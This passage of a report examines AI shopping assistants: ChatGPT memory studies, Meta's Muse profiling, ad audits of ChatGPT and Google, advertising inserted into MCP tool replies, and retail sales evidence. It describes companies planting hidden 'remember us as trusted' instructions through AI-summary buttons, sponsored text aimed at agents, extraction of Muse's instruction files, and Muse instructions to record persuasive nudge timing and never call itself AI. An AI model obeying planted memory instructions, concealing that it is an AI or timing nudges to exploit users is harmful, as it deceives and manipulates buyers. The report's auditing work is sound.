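Psychological content, found in 52 percent of memories, is often less intimate than the term suggests. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o look for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, beliefs and intentions. By far the most common was desire, which they define to include preferences and goals as well as wishes. It appeared in 73 percent of the psychological memories, or about 38 percent of all memories. "User likes Nirvana" would count as psychological, as would a memory that a user feared failing at major career decisions, which the researchers give as an example of how personal the memories can become.

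The coding was probably reliable for desires, but the 93 percent agreement is weaker evidence that it was reliable for the rarer categories. Knowledge, for instance, appeared in only about 4 percent of all memories, so a coder who never marked it would still agree with GPT-4o about 96 percent of the time.

Desires are the useful part of these memories for a shopping assistant. ChatGPT had stored at least one desire for 63 of the 65 people (97 percent), so it already had the beginnings of a preference profile for nearly all of them, whether or not they had ever shopped with it. Dash and colleagues describe desires as fairly durable, unlike passing emotions, though the surveys behind HorizonBench give some reason to doubt this.

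The memories also contained facts that could affect how an assistant treats a buyer, including economic details for 62 percent of participants and health information for 35 percent. OpenAI said at the time that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information such as health unless a user asked. Both percentages are less certain than those for desires, because GPT-4o and the human coders disagreed about personal data in roughly a quarter of cases. Notes about income are still a concern, because the models Wu and colleagues tested gave richer customers worse advice.

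Zaman and Hoque, who were mainly interested in health, had the open model Llama 3.3 70B classify each memory. It labeled 41 percent as containing health disclosures. That share is too high for most purposes, because 62 percent of these disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation. The model rated 82 percent of all the memories as posing no privacy risk.

They argue that ChatGPT turns temporary symptoms into permanent traits, citing examples such as a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". For a shopper, the equivalent would be a note about wanting soft ear pads that stays in memory after the ear infection that prompted it has cleared. But their figures suggest that ChatGPT left out most passing complaints. Symptoms made up 16 percent of health disclosures in conversations but only 4 percent in memories. High-risk material was about equally common in both, at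 3.6 percent.

### Whether the notes match what people said

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. They define the underlying measure as the share of a memory's words that also occur in a comparison text, so the figure appears to be an average overlap instead of a share of memories. The result depends heavily on the comparison text:

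| Text compared with the memory | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| The message just before it | 47% |
| Everything the user had said in that conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from all past conversations | 84% |

The last two rows include notes that ChatGPT wrote itself. If it misunderstood someone in March and repeated the mistake in May, the second note would match the first and score well. Stock words such as "user" would also match. A note can also share words with a message but get its meaning wrong. If the commuter writes "My brother likes heavy headphones" and the assistant saves "User likes heavy headphones," three of the note's four words match, but the note wrongly attributes the brother's preference to the commuter.

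GPT-4o's ratings are more informative because they take meaning into account. It rated 77 percent of memories as stating or paraphrasing something in the user's history, 14 percent as following logically from it, 5 percent as weakly supported, and 4 percent as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings and mostly agreed with them. Some of the memories rated as unsupported were probably correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to.

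In some of the weakly supported memories, ChatGPT may have mistaken a request for the user's own preference, an error that matters for shopping. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user, apparently working on a story, told ChatGPT to give someone a more interesting occupation than travel writer, and ChatGPT saved the new occupation as a fact.

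The researchers compared the memories with conversations but did not ask the 65 people whether the memories were true of them. A memory based on the commuter's present for her brother could therefore score well and still misrepresent her.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool to help people keep personal details out of ChatGPT's memory. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, the rewrites almost always revealed less about the user, and about nine in ten still got a useful answer. The commuter could ask which headphones fit over glasses without saying that she wears them. She would get the same advice that day but would have to mention glasses again next time.

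### A memory that rewrites itself

ChatGPT's memory has changed since these users donated their data. In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing saved memories with a background process called dreaming, which builds a picture of each user from their past chats. An early version had supplemented saved memories since April 2025. Both studies counted only saved memories, so their figures do not describe what dreaming keeps. It also makes less sense now to ask how many memories the user requested, because dreaming is designed to work without instructions.

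OpenAI presents the change partly as a way to fix outdated notes, which it calls a weakness of the old system. For example, a memory that someone is going to Singapore in July should later become a memory that they went. This works best for facts with a date attached, since the calendar wouldn't show that the commuter has stopped going to the gym.

Users can read a summary of what the process has learned, correct or dismiss details in it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. The summary gives only the highlights, and users have to ask the model for more detail. They could therefore miss a minor note, such as one about a favourite brand, that would matter only when they next went shopping. OpenAI reports that the new system recalls relevant facts better, but no outside group seems to have checked whether its memories of users are accurate.

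### The profiles inside Muse

Meta designed its assistant Muse to make suggestions unprompted, which requires it to know more about the user. According to Meta, Muse acts on details that a person mentioned only once, and it can turn a recipe saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if a user keeps the accounts together in Meta's account settings. Muse's information about a buyer can therefore include posts saved long before the assistant existed, but not Amazon orders, because Amazon blocks it. Those saved posts partly reflect what Instagram's algorithm showed the buyer.

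Meta lets users open the files where its AI agent Muse keeps its notes and instructions, so journalists could read them. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that Muse updates its profiles every hour. The profiles cover the user and the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, including "tensions and alliances" among them. Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night.

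Meta instructs Muse to infer goals, including ones the user has "not said out loud". This fits the company's view of its customers. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads the work on Muse: "Most people never say what they want." Wang's examples include opening a bakery and spending more time with family. An assistant that recognises such a wish could be a great help, but it could also mistakenly infer one from a few remarks. If the commuter often mentions a friend's recordings, Muse might conclude that she wants to make her own and start suggesting microphones.

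Muse's instructions contain a safeguard against this. The security researcher Karan Joshi got Muse to copy out its own files and passed them to WIRED. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which describes WIRED's report, the instructions call for a page on every person in the user's life. Muse must fill in these pages from evidence and treat an invented detail as worse than a gap. The rule should reduce outright fabrication, but it offers less protection against a mistaken inference such as the microphone theory, which would have some evidence behind it.

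Actual profiles may contain much less than Muse's instructions call for. When the Tom's Guide reporter asked her own Muse about herself, it listed her job, her home town, her three children and their interest in soccer. It gave no names for anyone outside her household. However, she had connected few apps, and according to the instructions, pages should start out sparse and fill up over time. Muse's answer may also have left out some of what was in its files.

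### Notes on how to influence someone

Meta also wants Muse to record how best to prompt each user. TIME found the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM" in Muse's instructions, not in anyone's profile. Such a note could help Muse time a reminder for someone who keeps forgetting to renew her insurance. It would be just as useful for timing a sales suggestion, perhaps when she is tired and less likely to compare prices.

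Some of this knowledge leaves the user's account. According to the instructions, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. TIME gives the example of a lesson about when nudges are most persuasive. Removing names protects privacy but does not make such a lesson less effective on other people. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and that they do not pass directly between users' machines. By default, Meta can use people's interactions to improve its AI, but users can opt out.

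Meta also wants users to feel close to Muse. It instructs the assistant to pick up on inside jokes and to "strengthen your relationship" with the user, and never to refer to itself as AI in voice conversations. A buyer who thinks of an assistant as a friend has less reason to suspect a sales pitch, but no experiment has measured whether feeling close to Muse makes people more willing to follow its shopping advice.

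Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It replied that Muse remembers what matters to people so that it can help them, and that users can always tell it to forget something. Users can also see and edit what it remembers, or reset it to delete everything. But even after a user tells Muse to forget something, the message in which they first shared the information may remain in the chat, and Meta instructs Muse not to mention this. TIME's report does not establish whether Muse could later relearn the information from that message.

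Meta has also promised an encrypted version that would keep even the company from reading a user's data. In September it said this version would come "later this year", but TIME reported on 6 October that users could not yet get it. Meta's *Muse Is Now Available in Australia* (2026), published in November, describes only the existing system, and there was still no sign of a launch in early December. Encryption would limit what Meta's staff can see, but Muse would still have the profile when it recommended a product.

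### The company's interest in a sale

Meta says that it does not share Muse conversations, or the information Muse keeps, with its advertising systems. If so, an advertiser on Instagram cannot use Muse's notes to pick out people who respond to late-night nudges. But Meta has another way to earn money from Muse. Reece quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling the company's annual conference that Meta expects to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions". Meta would then have the same interest in extra sales as any platform that charges commission, even if no advertiser ever saw the profiles. Muse's Australian partners already include the electronics retailer Kogan and the beauty chain MECCA.

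But neither TIME nor Tom's Guide reports an instruction to favour a seller, mention a sponsor or encourage spending, and Muse asks for approval before each purchase. The files are good evidence of what Meta set out to collect and how it wants Muse to behave, but they don't show whether a profile changed what a person bought. To find out, researchers would need to compare what Muse recommends to the same buyer with and without its notes, or before and after a shop agrees to pay a fee.

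The ChatGPT memories have the same limitation. Dash and colleagues, like Zaman and Hoque, examined how memories came about but not whether they affected later recommendations. An account might contain both a note about the commuter's income and a recommendation for expensive headphones, but the note may not have led to the recommendation.

### Notes planted by other companies

Third parties, as well as users and operators, can write to an assistant's memory. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant favourable notes about themselves through website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Along with the request for a summary, the button sent the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A few companies also tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

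Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different instructions of this type from 31 companies, in links sent by email. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields such as finance, health and recipes, and one sold security software.

A planted note could influence every later conversation on the subject, while paying for a high position in a list affects only one search. The note could also be mistaken for the user's own opinion. If an audio shop planted one, the commuter's assistant might recommend that shop for months, though neither she nor the assistant's operator had agreed to it. The operator would earn nothing from the bias, so in this case its interests would match hers.

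Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many memories contained such notes or whether anyone bought something because of one. It says that results varied between assistants and changed as companies improved their defences, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own assistant, Copilot. Links in email are an incomplete sample of the web, so the true number of companies could be much higher than 31. The advice for users is to look through an assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. This is easier with a list of separate notes than with a summary the assistant has written from them.

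## Audits of advertising and recommendations in deployed assistants

A company that wants assistants to mention it can plant notes in their memories or buy advertising, which the operators of several of the largest assistants now sell. These operators publish rules about where ads may appear and what information they use to select them, and outsiders can check some of the rules against what users see.

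### What the operators promise

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads are labelled, appear below the answer, and run only on the Free and low-cost Go plans. OpenAI promises in its user FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that advertisers cannot shape or rank ChatGPT's answers. By default, the model doesn't have access to the ads on the user's screen.

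If a ChatGPT user leaves ad personalisation on, OpenAI may use past chats and stored memories to choose an ad, though it doesn't pass those chats or memories to advertisers. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, an AI model reads the conversation and writes search queries for ads. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a brand's new shoes, the model might search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", even though the user never connected the two.

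The matching ads then enter what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual version of such an auction,

score = bid × relevance

and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose one headphone maker bids $5 per click and its ad has a relevance of 0.4, while another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The second wins by 2.4 to 2 and pays $2.50. A stored note that the commuter wears glasses could raise the score of a pair that fits over them, in which case the profile would help both her and the seller.

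ChatGPT's product recommendations are separate from its ads, but OpenAI has weakened its promise about them. Until mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* described product results as "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". OpenAI now says only that they are not ads, then lists factors ChatGPT considers, such as price, reviews and the user's memories. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* offers the cynical interpretation that the company is making room for marketing deals. However, the list doesn't include payment, and OpenAI may have dropped the promise without letting partnerships influence the results. The change is a good reason to audit the recommendations, but it isn't evidence that anyone has paid for them.

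Google can place ads above, below or within AI Overviews, the AI summaries on its search page, according to its *About ads and AI Overviews*. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) describes a paid listing in the middle of an answer from AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The listing appeared among the ordinary recommendations with a "Sponsored" tag. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 Google was extending AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions.

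Google also reversed its policy on personal data. In March 2026 it showed no ads to people who had connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode. Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* that in October Google began testing ads for them and changed its privacy policy so that information from those apps could shape the ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes the new help text, in which Google promises not to base ads "directly" on a Gmail inbox but allows itself to use summaries, excerpts and inferences from it. Under these terms, Google would not base ads directly on the commuter's receipt for her brother's present, but it could base them on a mistaken inference from the receipt that she likes expensive headphones.

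*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects the official positions of the companies behind most other assistants as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Paid placement | Information used to target ads | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | Current chat, plus past chats and memory if the user allows it | Late 2026 |
| Google AI Mode | Can be within the answer | Query, answer and interests, plus inferences from connected apps | October 2026 |
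| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, with a line linking the ad to the chat | The whole conversation in that session | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Chats may shape ads on Meta's other services | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | None among its product listings | Not stated | May 2026 |
| Claude | None | None | May 2026 |

Meta says it keeps Muse's notes away from its advertising systems, which differs from its policy for Meta AI. OpenAI similarly told Digiday that it does not use a dot's notes or connected apps to target ads, but it did not rule out putting ads in dots later, according to *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots'*.

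Some newer ad formats bring the advertiser into the conversation. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which users can chat with after clicking an ad, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Google is testing ads that contain an explanation of the product written by its Gemini model. Google calls the explanation independent, though it appears inside a seller's paid ad. Amazon has launched "Conversational Briefs", which let brands pay to influence relevant AI search results, AdExchanger reported in November. These formats could matter more than extra ad slots, because in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the assistant's descriptions swayed readers far more than a place at the top of the list did.

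### Checks on ChatGPT's ads

In August 2026, Emma Lurie and three colleagues published the first large audit of ChatGPT's ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, about one for every 35. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text, as OpenAI had promised, and generally promoted a company rather than a single product.

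Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so an account with $50,000 more income would have about 64 percent lower odds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The audit data are not enough to explain this pattern. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted ads.

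SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, tested more than 50,000 commercial prompts in ChatGPT and found ads on 26 percent of them, Search Engine Land reported. About one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt, according to SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. A few advertisers dominated some subjects, with Booking.com accounting for 63 percent of the travel ads.

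In 96 percent of placements, ChatGPT's answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This fits OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers, but it is weak evidence because an answer can recommend a company without citing its website. A stronger test would compare how often ChatGPT recommended the same companies before and after they bought ads.

SE Ranking also found ads on 29 percent of healthcare prompts, although OpenAI says ads cannot appear near conversations about personal health. This may not violate the policy, since a request for an electric toothbrush could count as healthcare without being about personal health. Someone would have to read the prompts to find out.

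### Asking the same question three times

Another audit, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), examined the recommendations themselves, using real questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers searched two public collections of conversations, one of them WildChat, with an AI filter and checked the results by hand, which left 2,528 requests for advice on what to buy or use. For the main test, they selected 117 general questions about physical products, with a median length of eight words, and kept the original spelling.

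In early September 2026, the researchers put each question three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and to Google Search, where they recorded any AI Overview. They used Dutch internet connections and did not log in, so the assistants had no memory or earlier conversation to draw on. An AI model then labelled the answers, and its agreement with human coders was moderate to good on the features below.

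| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a product in the first person, as in "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap between products when asked again | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Website shown most often, as a share of answers with sources | TechRadar, 14% | PCMag, 12% | Reddit, 35% |

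The overlap is the number of products two answers share, divided by the number of different products they name between them. If every answer named five products, ChatGPT's overlap of 0.18 would mean that two of its answers shared one or two, while two AI Overviews would share about three. These figures somewhat understate the agreement, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers to the same question differed from each other about as much as they differed from an AI Overview.

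ChatGPT's advice was therefore both the most confident and the least stable. If the commuter asks once and reads "my pick", she can't tell that the pick might be different if she asked again that afternoon. Several pairs may suit her equally well, so the variation isn't necessarily harmful, but it gives her little reason to treat the first answer as a considered judgment about her.

The assistants also relied on different websites. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4 percent of the sites they displayed, and about three-quarters of the comparisons had no sites in common. News and review sites made up 57 percent of the sites in ChatGPT's answers but only 25 percent in AI Overviews, where retailers and manufacturers together made up 34 percent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory, because they did not systematically check the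 AI model that classified the sites. The ten most common websites accounted for 18 to 24 percent of appearances, so no small group dominated overall. The audit did not rank brands, so it doesn't show whether any manufacturer had an advantage.

Tests run through an API, a connection for software developers, can't stand in for tests of the website that shoppers use. Many researchers use APIs because they are easier to control. But when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to both within a fraction of a second, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12 percent of their sources on average, and Gemini's shared 15 percent. The websites and APIs may have used different models.

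### Advertising aimed at the agent

Sellers address some ads to a buyer's assistant, so the buyer may never see them. Assistants often get information by calling outside tools, such as a price-comparison service, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model reads the tool's reply before it answers, and the tool's operator can include paid items in that reply.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how often this happens. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 addresses of possible MCP servers, the programs that provide such tools, and 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. The researchers sent test queries to tools that only look things up and used AI models to check the replies for ads. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the responding servers, or 0.57 percent, and 226 of these returned ads during the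 test. Among tools that users install on their own computers, the share was 0.04 percent.

The practice is therefore rare, but only 9.3 percent of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. Pouryousef and colleagues found that 42 percent had no label, did not name the advertiser, did not explain why the tool had selected the ad, did not state the commercial relationship and did not stand apart from ordinary results. About 65 percent of the links hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the operator's own website.

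The researchers had identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, but operators inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers. Most of these ads were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if someone buys. An affiliate link doesn't prove that the operator changed the results, because the operator may have added it to a product they would have listed anyway. The researchers found clearer cases, in which an operator added an item marked as sponsored, on only nine servers.

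Some tools chose their ads to fit the request. Pouryousef and colleagues sent repeated queries to 171 tools and compared the ads using the overlap measure from the recommendation audit. Identical queries returned nearly identical ads, with an overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic reduced the overlap by 0.42. Changing only the purpose, for instance from asking about something to asking to buy it, reduced it by 0.40. The amount of disclosure stayed the same.

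These figures count servers rather than the shoppers who use them, so one popular tool could matter more than hundreds of unused ones. The researchers could not test the nearly 160,000 addresses that required a login. They also did not check whether the ads in a tool's reply reached an assistant's answer. Even a labelled ad may lose its label at that step, since the models Wu and colleagues tested often left out sponsorship when they recommended something. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools mark each ad in a standard data field, so that the app can display the label whatever the model writes.

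Publishers can also put ads in the pages that agents read. TIME serves AI agents a version of its article on Muse with a block of unrelated sponsored material directly below the headline. The label names the Project Management Institute, a professional association, as both the sponsor and the source. The block contains definitions, tables of facts and ready-made answers to questions such as "Is a PMP certification worth it?" The PMP is the institute's own qualification. The answer calls it "widely considered a valuable certification" and cites the institute's survey finding that holders earn 17 percent more.

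This format suits a language model better than a human reader, who would probably skip a long list of facts about project management in an article on privacy. The block is clearly labeled, and a careful assistant could ignore it. But if a user later asked in the same conversation which certificate to get, the institute's claims would already be in the text the assistant was working from. No one has tested whether assistants repeat such claims, or whether they mention the sponsor when they do.

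### Telling payment apart from ordinary bias

Auditors can detect a missing label, a concentration of ads among a few companies, or an answer that changes when they repeat the question. It is much harder to establish that payment changed a recommendation. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(recommended with the commercial arrangement) − P(recommended without it)

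An auditor can normally see what an assistant shows but not why. For example, Google has an agreement that gives it access to Reddit's data, which might explain Reddit's prominence in AI Overviews. But OpenAI has one too, and Reddit was not among the two most common sources in ChatGPT's answers. Reddit also contains a lot of product advice, so Google's system might favour it even without a deal. Qiu and Mei add that paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products and manipulation by outsiders can all produce similar results on the screen.

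An auditor could get the missing comparison by tracking recommendations in a country before and after ads arrive there, or before and after a partnership begins. Answers vary so much that this takes many repetitions. Suppose a brand of headphones appears in 30 percent of answers to one question before a deal and 40 percent afterwards. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, an auditor would need about 350 answers from each period, whereas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected three per question from each website. A model update between the two periods could also change the recommendations, as one did in the mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues.

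Auditors also can't tell whether a promoted product suited the buyer. Tests run without logging in involve no particular buyer, and tests run with simulated accounts can only check products against preferences the auditors invented. Auditors could learn from company records what the ranking system rewards, but not whether a recommended product suited the person who bought it.

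## What sales figures and surveys show about buyers' benefit

Unlike outside auditors, retailers can see who bought what and who returned it. They publish little of this information, mostly in announcements to investors and advertisers, which are largely about sales.

### Where the sales figures come from

On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon said that shoppers who click a sponsored prompt buy 48 percent more often and spend 21 percent more on average than those who don't. A sponsored prompt is a paid suggestion that opens a conversation about a product with Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping. City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails* cites these numbers, among others, as a sign that assistants help brands sell more. But shoppers chose whether to click, and someone who clicks a question about headphones is probably already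 thinking of buying a pair.

Amazon Ads gives advertisers a much smaller figure in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), reporting that adding prompts to a brand's ad increases conversions, or completed purchases, by 6 percent. Both figures can be right because the 6 percent covers everyone who sees the ad. If the people who click would otherwise make one in eight purchases, and the prompt led them to buy 48 percent more often, total purchases would rise by 6 percent. A weaker effect on a larger group could produce the same increase. Amazon Ads also reports that seven in ten customers who buy after clicking such a prompt are new to the brand. Some may have found something better than their usual brand, while the ad may have drawn others away from a product that suited them.

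When Target announced its third-quarter results on 18 November 2026, chief executive Michael Fiddelke told investors that users of its Ask Target assistant buy at about twice the rate of other shoppers. He added that "volumes aren't high yet", according to Digiday's *As AI shopping assistants multiply, retailers race to take back the purchase funnel*. Target had launched the assistant only in October and was still testing it, so the comparison covers a few weeks of early users.

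The software company Adobe tracks people who reach American retail sites by clicking a link in an AI service. Chain Store Age reported that these visitors bought 38 percent less often than others in March 2025 and 42 percent more often a year later. On Cyber Monday 2026 the difference reached 72 percent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Assistants may have become much better at finding products in that time. Different people may also have begun to use them, or people may have begun to click through only once they had nearly decided.

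Another analytics company, Quantum Metric, found the opposite. In the five days before Cyber Monday, 3.01 percent of visits from AI services ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82 percent of all visits, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). The two companies measured different days and probably different shops. Adobe also has a commercial interest, because it sells a tool that helps brands monitor how they appear in AI answers.

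City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* reports Adobe's figure that 72 percent of shoppers who used AI assistants said they were less likely to return what they bought. This is a self-report, and the number of purchases they actually returned could differ considerably.

The same article cites an Adobe finding that these shoppers spent 45 percent longer on retail sites. Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds* reported that the difference was 59 percent by July 2026. Adobe's Vivek Pandya presented that figure, along with others, as evidence that AI reduces the time people need to find products. Longer visits are weak evidence of time saved, especially since the figure leaves out the time spent with the chatbot beforehand. The extra minutes could reflect careful comparison or difficulty in finding the right product.

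### How an assistant with no effect can appear to double sales

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop's website, 200 to buy something and 800 to browse. Of those who came to buy, 20 percent make a purchase, compared with 4 percent of the browsers, whether or not they use the shop's assistant. Half of those who came to buy try the assistant, but only one in eight browsers does.

| | Used the assistant | Did not use it |
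|---|---|---|
| Came to buy | 100 people, 20 purchases | 100 people, 20 purchases |
| Browsing | 100 people, 4 purchases | 700 people, 28 purchases |
| Share who bought | 24 of 200, or 12% | 48 of 800, or 6% |

As at Target, users of the shop's assistant buy at twice the rate of other shoppers. But the shop's assistant changed nobody's decision, and the shop would have made the same 72 sales without it. The difference in buying rates is a selection effect, meaning that the two groups differ because of who joined them.

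Users of shopping assistants differ from other customers. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, of whom 6.1 percent had tried its assistant. Those who had tried it spent 797 minutes logged in and made 150 searches, compared with 355 minutes and 67 searches for the others. Yan and colleagues caution that heavy users see the assistant's icon more often, so they may try it without being any keener on AI.

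When people switched back and forth between the assistant's chat and hotel search, 43 percent of their shopping trips ended in an order, compared with 18 percent when they used only the chat. A company could make the same assistant look effective or ineffective by choosing which figure to report.

A randomised rollout would remove the selection effect. If the shop in the example gave the assistant to a random half of its visitors, each half would contain about 100 people who came to buy and 400 who came to browse. About 7.2 percent of each half would buy something, and the shop would correctly conclude that its assistant had no effect.

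### A randomised rollout

One large cross-border shopping platform did randomise. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven experiments that it ran between September 2023 and June 2024. These are the results for four of them:

| What the AI did | What other customers got | Sales | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% | No significant change |
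| Interpreted searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% | No significant change |
| Added product descriptions | The existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% | −3.9% |
| Wrote marketing messages | Messages written by staff | +1.6%, not significant | −11.4% |

The first experiment comes closest to testing a shopping assistant. Among 44,614 people who had asked for help before buying, the chatbot raised the share who bought something from about 6.0 to 7.3 percent. This comparison may overstate the chatbot's benefit, because customers without it were told that nobody could help, which might have put some off. In further tests, the chatbot did about as well as human staff, so much of the original gain may have come from getting any answer at all. Customers who had a chatbot with human backup spent 11.5 percent more than those served only by humans, though the evidence for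 that difference is weaker.

The chatbot didn't significantly change how much each buyer spent, so there is no sign that it pushed people toward more expensive goods. To check whether it had led people to make poor purchases, Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found no increase, while the share of favourable ratings rose slightly. If the additional buyers had mostly been misled, returns would probably have risen.

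This is the best evidence from company data that buyers benefit, but it has limitations. Orders averaged only about $27, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep a disappointing product when returning it is too much trouble. The platform did not release the conversations, so the researchers could not separate useful information from persuasion. One of them worked for the platform, and two had consulted for it. The experiment compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so it did not measure what a stored profile of the buyer would add.

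### The case for personalisation

ITIF argues that such a profile gives people more control over their purchases. Online shops offer more products than anyone could compare, and the paper draws on the cognitive scientist Herbert Simon's point that abundant information makes attention scarce. A system that narrows the choice to relevant products reduces searching and can turn up niche products a buyer would never have found. ITIF calls this "practical autonomy" and notes that people can still ignore a recommendation.

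An assistant can also help people who cannot express their needs in keywords. On Ctrip, 42 percent of chat requests were about attractions, which Yan and colleagues treat as exploratory questions that are hard to put into keywords. Users over 50 were more than twice as likely to have tried the assistant as those under 24. The search experiment that Fang and colleagues analysed is more direct evidence, because the AI increased sales mainly by interpreting what people meant. New and infrequent customers also gained more from the platform's AI tools than experienced ones did.

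ITIF's evidence for better matches is less convincing. ITIF points out that recommendations account for as much as 35 percent of Amazon's sales by some estimates, and that people keep using personalised services despite telling pollsters that they worry about privacy. Continued use does suggest that people find a service worth having as a whole, but a buyer may sensibly keep an assistant that saves her hours even though it sometimes costs her money. Being free to ignore a recommendation also does little for her if she never sees the alternative.

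In an experiment that Amit Zac and Michal Gal describe in ProMarket, AI chatbots directed shoppers to established brands at higher prices without a clear improvement in quality. The shoppers may have saved time but paid too much, and the results suggest that the cost to buyers could be substantial.

### What buyers say about assistants

In June 2026 the Shanghai Consumer Council published a survey with 4,308 responses. City News Service reported that 85 percent of respondents had tried using AI to select products, but only 16 percent believed its recommendations accurately matched their needs. The council collected the responses through its account on the messaging app WeChat, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The 16 percent may also leave out people who found the recommendations roughly right but hesitated to call them accurate.

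Adobe's surveys are much more favourable. According to etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026), 81 percent of the 1,000 American consumers in one survey said AI improved their online shopping. PYMNTS's *AI Traffic Outperforms Paid Search for US Retailers, Adobe Says* reported that 66 percent of respondents in another believed that AI tools give accurate results. The more and less favourable surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they don't establish that Americans get better recommendations. A shopper could also agree with both sets of results if an assistant made shopping easier but seldom found quite the right product.

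Many people want help without giving up the decision. HomePage News' *Shoppers Want Conversational AI Assistance, Not Purchasing Decisions* (2026) reports that the software company Coveo surveyed 4,000 consumers in the United States and Britain and found that they expected AI to explain and assist but not to decide what they should buy. City News Service reports that only 16 percent of the more than 10,000 consumers surveyed by China's National Business Daily wanted AI to handle tasks such as comparing prices and selecting products.

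For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much they wanted to automate tasks in nine areas of life. The study covered 45 tasks, and each person judged one from each area. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent or expected to save money, and less when they feared losing the satisfaction of doing the task themselves. Concern about privacy was not independently linked to how much automation they wanted. In their own words, many said that AI could do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say.

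Shopping was not one of the nine areas, and it probably varies as much from one purchase to another as the areas did from each other. The commuter might gladly let an assistant reorder coffee but enjoy choosing headphones.

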